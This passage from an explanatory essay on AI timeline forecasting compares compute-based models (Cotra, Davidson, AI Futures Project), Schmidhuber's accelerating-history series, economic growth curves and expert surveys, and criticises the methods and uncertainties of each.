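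We can't tell from a falling curve alone whether better algorithms or bigger computers caused the fall. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) thinks, in *gw's Shortform*, that two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power arrived at the same time. If so, the curve is steep because the company is catching up, and it should flatten out. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may be an artifact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but does not rule it out. There is well under a year of data after the bend, which is too little to extend the line very far.

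Log-perplexity also misses half of what developers do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. His examples, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports them, are striking:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
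| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of the four models at prediction but ranked third in ability. Anyone who forecast ability from prediction alone would have missed the largest gains of 2024 and 2025.

### Do brains tell us anything about chips?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of AI, rejected Cotra's approach in a dialogue published in late 2021. His main argument was that brains and chips use computing so differently that knowing how much one needs doesn't help estimate how much the other needs. Similarly, an engineer can't work out how much kerosene an airliner needs from the few grams of fat a swallow burns crossing the Mediterranean. He thought this problem applied to every anchor, so averaging them would not produce an informative estimate.

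He also argued that the computing needed depends on what people know. With poor methods the requirement might be enormous, and each good idea lowers it by a factor nobody can state in advance. Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 from what he knew of the retina, and it did not usefully date human-level AI. Yudkowsky accepted that AGI would come eventually, since brains show that the problem can be solved, but thought that people almost never correctly predict the timing of such inventions more than a couple of years ahead.

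He nevertheless thought that Cotra's dates were too late, because if the present approach would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. There is some tension between calling a method uninformative and saying which way it errs. He answered that his opinion of the dates came from his own view of AI, not from her model.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method doesn't offer the precise date critics wanted from it. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but values the method because it sets a rough limit on how long AI will take to arrive. If even a wasteful way of training becomes affordable this century, AI is unlikely to take much longer than that, and better ideas can only bring it forward. In an earlier summary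 on Cold Takes, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he conceded that the method's complexity makes it less reliable, but still considered it the best available estimate.

Karnofsky's reply works only if the computing power would be enough. Anyone who thinks current learning methods lack an essential ingredient, as Schmidhuber thinks language models do, will not accept that running them with more computing power must eventually succeed.

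Events since 2021 have partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Ability has risen fairly steadily with effective compute, as Cotra assumed, and Astral Codex Ten finds no change since then large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. But Cotra's dates were wrong because of her input for algorithmic progress, which represents human knowledge, so Yudkowsky's second argument has held up better than her other critics' objections. The blogger nostalgebraist, for example, objected that her model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, but that assumption has held so far.

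Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation company Apollo Research, made the more practical criticism that Cotra's model understated the uncertainty in its forecast because she had entered the rates of progress as single numbers instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Cotra's model leaves out a feedback loop. Once AI systems can do part of the research that improves AI, progress should accelerate. Davidson added this loop in 2023. In his model, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks as effective compute increases, and the extra research raises effective compute further. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

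What happens after AI has taken over all of the research depends largely on a parameter called r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If the number of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research, each doubling of total research makes the software 2^r times as efficient, so research proceeds 2^r times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much research, so it takes 2 ÷ 2^r times as long as the last one. Doublings therefore get faster only if r is greater than 1. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and if the first takes six months, the entire infinite series takes a year.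 When r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

Real systems would reach some physical limit before completing an endless series, so the formula describes a tendency. It also assumes that research needs only thinking. If a tenth of research time were spent waiting for experiments that AI could not shorten, research could never speed up more than tenfold.

Estimating r is difficult because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the old methods would have taken 10^26, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. At the scale of 2025, however, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller number is the relevant one when software improves rapidly while the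 stock of chips stays the same.

Davidson thinks this bias is small in practice, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, too short a time for their training runs to grow much. Even a small bias could decide the outcome if r is near the threshold for an explosion. With his invented numbers, correcting the bias would lower an estimate of r from 1.2 to 0.9, changing the forecast from an explosion to a fizzle.

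#### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, models AI progress as a series of named milestones. AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

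The original version used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The result depends mostly on how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must become. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised both estimates in April. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and his required horizon from three years of work to one, and his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

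A simple extrapolation shows how much these inputs matter. From a horizon of 8 hours, reaching three working years (about 6,000 hours) takes 9.6 doublings, or 53 months at the old rate, while reaching one working year takes 8 doublings, or 32 months at the new rate. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and the group acknowledged in August that perhaps no finite horizon does.

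Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other methods. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. It extrapolates the growth of uplift minus one. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in eighteen months.

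In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the forecasters in their group now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

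One outside estimate, with a stated range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, moved the forecast by more than a year. A model with a feedback loop should be this sensitive, since a small change in present speed compounds, but the sensitivity is also a reason to treat the output as provisional. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75 percent.

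Commentators also disagree about how to interpret the new evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it started training them to reason by reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic's may have gone through the same one-time change a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, because it traces an earlier acceleration in three of four measures to reasoning models. On this reading, there is no feedback loop to extrapolate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that time horizons are measured on tidy tasks with clear answers, and that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons and slower growth. Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the update but not its size, and in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman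 AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

The milestones also cover less than Schmidhuber's forecast. A system could replace every researcher at an AI company and still be unable to use robot hands to run its own experiments.

| Model | Main inputs | Central date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain estimate, price of computing | 2010 or 2030 | Hardware matches a brain |
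| Cotra, 2020 | Training compute, spending, algorithms | 2052 | Transformative AI |
| Davidson, 2023 | The same, with AI doing research | 2043 | AGI |
| Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data | The same, with faster algorithmic progress | 2030 | AGI |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Present speed-up from AI, growth in effective compute | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

### Where self-generated tasks would enter

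None of these models has a separate input for self-generated tasks, though *AI 2027* comes closest. In the scenario, as the researcher Gavin Leech describes it, the leading company pulls away from its rivals by late 2025, partly because its better models can generate or acquire better training data, an advantage that compounds. In reality, several companies ended up at about the same level. Leech took this as weak evidence that AI-generated data was not yet having that effect.

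The simplest way to include self-generated tasks would be to treat them as one more algorithmic improvement. If they let a system learn the same things with a tenth of the computing, the forecast date would come about a year earlier, assuming 10.7-fold annual growth. A single saving of this kind matters little, but self-generated tasks would change the forecast much more if they raised the growth rate, for instance because a stronger solver also invents more instructive problems.

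Machines that set their own tasks could also supply training experience. Cotra's long-horizon anchor, in the worked example above, requires 10^14 examples of twelve days each, or about three trillion years of practice. No collection of human records could provide that much, so a machine would have to get most of it from simulated worlds, more than people could build by hand. The anchor includes the computing for the learner but largely omits the computing needed to generate and check those worlds, which would raise the total.

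The experiments on stalling suggest a third change, which would push the dates back. If the first round of self-play raises a test score by 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 20 points, however much computing the developer buys. A model that counts only effective compute includes neither such ceilings nor an input for how quickly outside information could raise them.

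If Schmidhuber is right that only machines that set their own goals become truly general, the models' dates are too early for any developer who neglects self-set goals. Where developers already train on generated tasks, measured algorithmic progress includes the benefit but doesn't separate it from other gains.

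## Arguments from the acceleration of history

Schmidhuber has a second method for estimating a date, which hardly depends on computing power. He lists the great turning points of human history, observes that the gaps between them keep shrinking, and calculates that they would shrink to nothing in about 2040. He calls that moment Omega, a name he took from the French thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Others call it the singularity.

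Like ever-faster doublings of software, such a series has an end date because gaps of 80, 40, 20 years and so on never add up to more than 160 years.

Schmidhuber first applied this to computing in *The New AI* and spelled out the series in 2006. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage conceived a program-controlled computer in the 1830s, Gödel, Turing and Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing between 1931 and 1941, and the World Wide Web appeared in 1990. The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. If they keep halving, the next upheaval was due in 2015 and the series ends in 2040. In 2003 he was confident that the 2015 upheaval, if it came, would involve universal learning algorithms and searches like the Gödel machine's. Neural networks advanced quickly around 2015, but by other means.

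### The two versions

The 2006 version covers history since modern humans left Africa. It starts 2^9, or 512, lifetimes of 80 years before Omega, and each later date halves the remaining time. In the 2012 talk in Lausanne, Schmidhuber started 40,000 years before Omega and cut the remaining time to a quarter at each step.

| Years before 2040 | Date | Events in the 2006 version | Events in the 2012 version |
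|---|---|---|---|
| 40,960 | 39,000 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa | The same |
| 20,480 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow | |
| 10,240 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture, permanent settlements | Agriculture, first villages |
| 5,120 | 3100 BCE | Writing, first high civilisations | |
| 2,560 | 520 BCE | Greek science and democracy, major religions | The same |
| 1,280 | 760 | Printing in China, Islamic science | |
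| 640 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, Reformation | Renaissance, printing press, voyages of exploration |
| 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines | |
| 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern chemistry | The same, and the start of the population explosion |
| 80 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA | |
| 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web | The Web, cheap computers, mobile phones |
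| 20 | 2020 | Many computers more powerful than a brain | |
| 10 | 2030 | Perhaps runaway self-improving machines | Left open |

Taking a quarter is the same as halving twice, so the 2012 version keeps every other date, apart from rounding. It repeats the same pattern with half the events, so it isn't a second piece of evidence. The missing events include writing, which Schmidhuber had called the most important invention of recorded history. Yet in Lausanne he used the word "precisely" for the matches with early agriculture, the Greeks and the major religions, and the Renaissance. If the pattern looks just as good without writing or the steam engine, the particular events are weak evidence for it.

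In 2014 he found a longer version that begins with the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and still ends around 2040, according to *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023). Repeatedly dividing 13.8 billion years by four, as he did with the 40,000 years, gives dates of about 1217, 1834 and 1989, instead of the 1415, 1884 and 2001 he gave in Lausanne. The first date now falls in the time of Genghis Khan rather than the Renaissance.

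### How easily events fit

In 2006 Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent". The dates are so closely spaced that 30 percent of all the years since 39,000 BCE lie within 10 percent of one of them. Between 320 and 640 years before Omega, for example, the years from 320 to 352 and from 576 to 640 fall within this margin, a total of 96 years out of 320. If a historian has five candidate events scattered at random across each such period, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent.

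Some of his events fall outside the allowed error. The Mongol Empire was at its largest around 1279 and the Reformation began in 1517, so each is nearly twice the allowed error away from 1400.

The choice of events can also move Omega itself. Suppose somebody prefers 2100. The seven earliest entries still fit, because a shift of 60 years is less than 10 percent of 640. Only the recent events need replacing:

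| Years before Omega | Date if Omega is 2040 | Schmidhuber's events | Date if Omega is 2100 | Events that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines | 1780 | Watt's steam engine, American and French revolutions |
| 160 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines | 1940 | First programmable computers, nuclear fission |
| 80 | 1960 | Spacecraft, commercial computers | 2020 | Large language models, mRNA vaccines |

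The second list seems no worse than the first. The end date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few events, which are the hardest to rank. Schmidhuber himself wrote in his other 2006 paper that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance.

François Meyer was perhaps the first person to propose a law of acceleration in human history. According to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Meyer's 1947 list placed developmental upswings at 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Each gap is about 40 percent as long as the one before. If that continued, the series would end around 2180.

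### Memory as an explanation

Schmidhuber himself raised the best-known objection to the pattern, which is that people may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space in a history book as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. If each stretch gets one chapter, the chapters cover shorter periods as they approach the author's own time, whether or not history has sped up.

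He imagined a historian in 1525. Printing had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus had sailed 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, the next ones are 12, 6 and 3 years, and they shrink to zero around 1540. The historian might also have included other events that seemed just as important then but that most people have since forgotten.

Ray Kurzweil tried to avoid this sort of bias by combining lists from several authorities. Schmidhuber replied that these authorities were all contemporaries, so they presumably shared the bias. He also admitted that he might notice patterns that suited him and ignore others, because he was born in 1963, wanted to witness Omega, and could not expect to live long past 2040.

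The memory explanation is plausible, but Meyer's list fits it poorly, because the gaps would shrink to zero more than two centuries after he wrote. Four dates are too few to decide the matter. A better test would compare lists that historians wrote in 1600, 1750 and 1900. If memory is responsible, each list should converge soon after it was written. The lists would then not be evidence of acceleration, though history might still have accelerated.

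### A bell curve instead of a convergence

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks the acceleration is ending. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, compiled 128 events from sources that included the astronomer Carl Sagan, a Nobel laureate and ChatGPT. He grouped them into 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to the emergence of AI in 2023. He then defined

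importance = complexity added × years until the next milestone

and assumed that all 14 milestones are equally important. If that importance is 1, the complexity a milestone adds is simply 1 divided by the wait for the next one. AI arrived 28 years after the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995, so the Internet added 1/28, or 0.036. Fire was followed by a wait of 433,000 years, so by this measure the Internet added about 15,000 times as much complexity as fire.

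Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve to these values. The curve peaks between the Internet and AI. It gives AI a value of 0.035, which means a wait of 29 years until the next milestone, in 2052. Using only the 56 events that appeared at least twice in his sources, he got 2050. The milestone after that would come between 2085 and 2092, and the gaps between later milestones would keep growing.

Modis justifies weighting the 14 milestones equally by saying that all of them are of the highest importance. But events can all be very important and still differ tenfold in importance. If the Internet mattered twice as much as the average milestone, its complexity would be 0.071 and the curve would change shape near its peak. Modis also combined 19 events from around 1900, including electricity, the aeroplane and the First World War, into one milestone. Splitting them would create several very short gaps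 between milestones.

Because complexity is only the inverse of the gap, the bell curve is another curve drawn through the spacing of chosen events. The last five gaps are about 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. None of the gaps in his data is longer than the one before it. They have been shrinking more slowly, but the lengthening exists only in the extrapolation. Simpler extrapolations from the same 14 dates give quite different futures:

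| Assumption about the gaps | Next milestone | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| They follow Modis's bell curve | 2050 to 2052 | Never |
| They keep shrinking at the latest rate, from 44 years to 28 | 2041 | 2072 |
| They shrink at the average rate since the domestication of fire | 2035 | 2046 |

After someone told Modis to add Facebook to his list, he wrote that forgetting could by itself explain the crowding of milestones. He now replies that the greatest milestones are remembered, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for such events to be forgotten. This answers the worry about forgetting, but not the worry that people overrate recent events, as Modis may have done when he declared AI a milestone within two years of the date he gave it.

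An earlier forecast by Modis provides a partial test. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022) compared a bell curve with continued exponential growth. Exponential growth would have produced five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, but Modis saw none. The bell curve predicted the next one in 2033. Modis later counted AI as that milestone, which had arrived ten years early, so the bell curve did better than the exponential but still predicted too much slowing. A supporter of the exponential could also dispute his count by naming the smartphone, gene editing and AlphaGo.

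Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that a very simple equation describes series of milestones spanning billions of years. Another version of the study, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, puts the equation's singularity around 2027. Korotayev does not expect an explosion then, and thinks the date more likely marks the point after which global change begins to slow.

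### Measuring growth instead of choosing events

A forecaster can avoid choosing milestones by studying a quantity such as population or economic output. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over 2,000 years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it tracked the real population well in the 1970s and 1980s, but the population began to fall behind it around 1993. Birth rates were falling, and the global rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

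David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did the same for the world's economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The basic equation is

growth rate = s × (output)^B

where s and B are constants. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is positive, a bigger economy grows faster. Economists have a good explanation for why it might. A larger and richer population produces more new ideas, and unlike a field or a plough, everyone can use the same idea at once.

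Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent and the next doubling takes only 68 percent as long. Output last doubled between 2000 and 2019. At that ratio, the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many would fit into the 41 years from 2019 to 2060. The intervals in Schmidhuber's series shrink in a similar way, but they separate events from history books rather than doublings of output.

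Roodman's full model, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), also includes random shocks such as plagues. Its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. That is close to Omega, and it does not depend on anyone's judgment of which historical events, such as the Renaissance, were important. The early data are rough, however. The output figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of 400 dollars.

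The model also fits worst in the periods that matter most for a forecast. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the model predicts from earlier data, and all four data points since 1990 are lower than it predicts. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Falling birth rates can explain why the acceleration stopped. For most of history, more output meant more people and therefore more ideas, but people in rich societies now have fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that if new ideas also get harder to find, the population must grow just to keep economic growth steady.

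AI could restore the missing feedback, because a richer economy can build more computers to do research even if people don't have more children. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. That view supports Schmidhuber's expectation of drastic change, but if capable AI causes the acceleration, the historical curve can't also be evidence that such AI will arrive by 2040.

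### Why the infinity is not a forecast

Taken literally, Roodman's curve implies that world output will grow about 62-fold in the first 11 months of 2046 and become infinite soon afterwards. That is impossible on a planet with finite matter and energy. Schmidhuber's series has the same problem, since it puts infinitely many historic revolutions in the last two days before Omega.

The equation predicts infinite output because it relies on assumptions that are harmless when growth is slow. It treats innovation as a smooth flow that spreads around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to build and adopt, and even short delays keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. The equation also leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added them to a related simulation and let growth deplete them, output shot up and then collapsed.

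He therefore sees the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable and that some neglected factor will eventually take over. The result could be a much faster kind of growth, a slowdown or a collapse, and there is no way to tell which from the curve.

Events can come faster and faster without converging on a date. If the gaps between them are 60, 30, 20, 15, 12 years and so on, each 60 divided by its place in the series, the gaps shrink towards zero but their total grows without limit. After the first two gaps, an observer might well think that they were halving and announce an end date 30 years away. The economist Ronald Lee built a similar model in 1988, in which population and technology can keep growing faster without ever becoming infinite.

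## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Dates forecast by fitting curves to history depend on which events or data the forecaster picks. Another approach is to ask the people who build AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022 to take a survey in October 2023. They offered a $50 reward, and 2,778 people responded, 15 percent of those they reached.

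The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of reaching this level by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047.

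The date for even odds was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Over the next year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. That is 35 years after Schmidhuber's Lausanne talk, so the researchers' combined forecast roughly agrees with his "few decades".

### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Those respondents gave even odds of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The gap is hard to make sense of, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

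The two groups got different questionnaires. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, the group asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some may also have taken "occupations" to mean only physical work, or may have estimated when employers would actually replace people. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right. The gap has appeared in every round since 2016.

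The forecast also depends on the format of the answer. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents gave a 50 percent chance within 17 years (by 2040) in the first format and within 34 years (by 2057) in the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate. Wording alone doesn't explain the shift since 2022, because even 2057 is earlier than the combined date from the 2022 survey.

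The researchers also have to turn thousands of answers into one date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this takes several judgement calls. Suppose one person is certain of 2030, another of 2040 and a third of 2120. Averaging their probabilities gives a two-thirds chance by 2040, so the combined forecast passes 50 percent in that year. Averaging their dates gives 2063.

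### Newer surveys

AI Impacts, which runs this series, asked the same questions again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the date for all tasks had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. In April 2026, before those answers were published, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, used 2047 as the latest figure from a large survey.

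The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks a standing group of experts new questions every month. It also asks superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions on all sorts of subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

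- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

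The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that machines do not reach the milestone this century. Including that chance gives 0.8 × 50 = 40 percent by 2050 and 0.8 × 75 = 60 percent by 2065, so the probability reaches 50 percent in about 2057. The calculation is rough because the median answers may come from different people.

The panel's AGI does not have to do physical tasks and is allowed to cost more than a human worker, so in those respects it should be easier to build than a machine that does every task more cheaply than people. Yet the panel's date is later than 2042, the date from the December 2024 survey. Either the two groups hold different opinions, or how the question was asked affected the answers more than what it asked about.

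Volunteer forecasters expect AGI sooner. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of nearly 2,000 contributors, was 2033 in early 2026. In 2020 it had been about 2070. The Metaculus definition of AGI is fairly demanding, since it requires a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave even odds of AGI by 2041.

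The shortest timelines come from a survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 by the news site Cybernews. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the results, the survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22 percent thought that AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five years, so the median answer falls between 2029 and 2031. Even if the 103 were a random sample of researchers, the 22 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

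| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| | | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task, as above | 2042 |
| | | Every occupation, as above | 2098 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | General AI, including some robotics | 2033 |
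| Samotsvety | January 2026 | AGI | 2041 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that non-physical AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, Cybernews | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |

In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Voss 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). The survey is often cited against early dates, but this opinion is about a method and implies no date. Schmidhuber shares it and still thinks AGI is close. Similarly, 52 percent of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while about two thirds thought it existed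 or would arrive within five years.

Schmidhuber differs from the experts mainly in confidence. In *Scientist*, a Science in Poland interview from around the time of a Falling Walls conference, he said he would be "very surprised" if AI did not become more intelligent than people within a few decades. The LEAP experts' figures imply only about a 60 percent chance of this by 2065, although the chance rises to 80 percent by 2100, a period that covers the lifetimes he had in mind in Lausanne.

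### Who answers

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary posted to an online forum, describes a survey with a 15 percent response rate, so the results don't directly show what the other 85 percent think. One reader objected in a reply that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. If those researchers also expect slower progress, the published dates are too early.

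Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the survey only vaguely in the invitations. They also checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents and found no large effect. These precautions were sensible, but such checks mostly compare known characteristics, such as where people work, and cannot reveal the opinions of people who never answered.

Selection could also make the forecast dates too late. The December 2024 survey had a response rate of about 10 percent, and its researchers think it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues the survey recruits from. Those employees see new models months before anyone else. They also stand to gain financially and professionally from rapid progress, so including more of them would add both better information and a stronger bias.

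The mix of respondents can change the result even when everyone answers. In the 2023 survey, people who earned their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists, while 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. Metaculus contributors choose their own questions, and people who expect AI to matter soon are probably more likely to choose questions about it.

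No one knows how far these biases offset each other. The surveys are still good evidence that informed opinion varies widely. They are also good evidence that it has moved towards earlier dates, because the shift appears both in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers and on Metaculus.

### Machines that choose their own problems

None of these surveys included a question about when machines will choose their own problems, so they measure expert opinion on only part of Schmidhuber's forecast. One of the 39 specific tasks in the 2023 survey is to conduct a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2042, 19 years after the survey. But a person supplies the research question in one sentence, so the task leaves out choosing the problem, which is the part of the work most relevant here.

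In another task, closer in spirit to Schmidhuber's curious machines, the AI spends time in a virtual world and then has to write down the equations that govern that world. It would probably have to devise its own experiments, although people would still have set the goal. Respondents expected AI to manage this in 12 years, or 2035.

The survey questions closest to the topic of self-set tasks are about AI that does AI research, since a fully automated researcher would have to decide what to investigate. The Cybernews survey asked about recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. About 26 percent of respondents thought it already existed, and 21 percent expected it within two years. A system could meet this definition while working through a list of ideas written by people.

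Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a set of LEAP questions on whether AI will speed up its own development. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) and the same institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that progress equal to that of 2018 to 2024 would soon take two years instead of six. The median answer was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The superforecasters' figure rose to 18 percent on the condition that AI systems outperformed people on month-long research projects.

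Fitting six years into two requires tripling the pace. The November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is threefold only at the top of its range. It also covers only one company, so it does not settle the question.

Experts are less sure about what happens after machines reach human level. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence, and 60 percent after thirty years. Schmidhuber expects curious machines to improve themselves quickly once they get there.

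### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts deserve more trust if similar forecasts have been right before. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. A date in that range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to seem important but far enough away that they may never have to explain a failure.

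The December 2024 survey falls in the same range, with a median 18 years ahead. But the researchers' predicted date has moved earlier, from 45 years ahead in 2016 to 18 years ahead in 2024, whereas a forecast that always stayed twenty years away would move a year later every year. This is evidence that the researchers are responding to events, though they could be overreacting.

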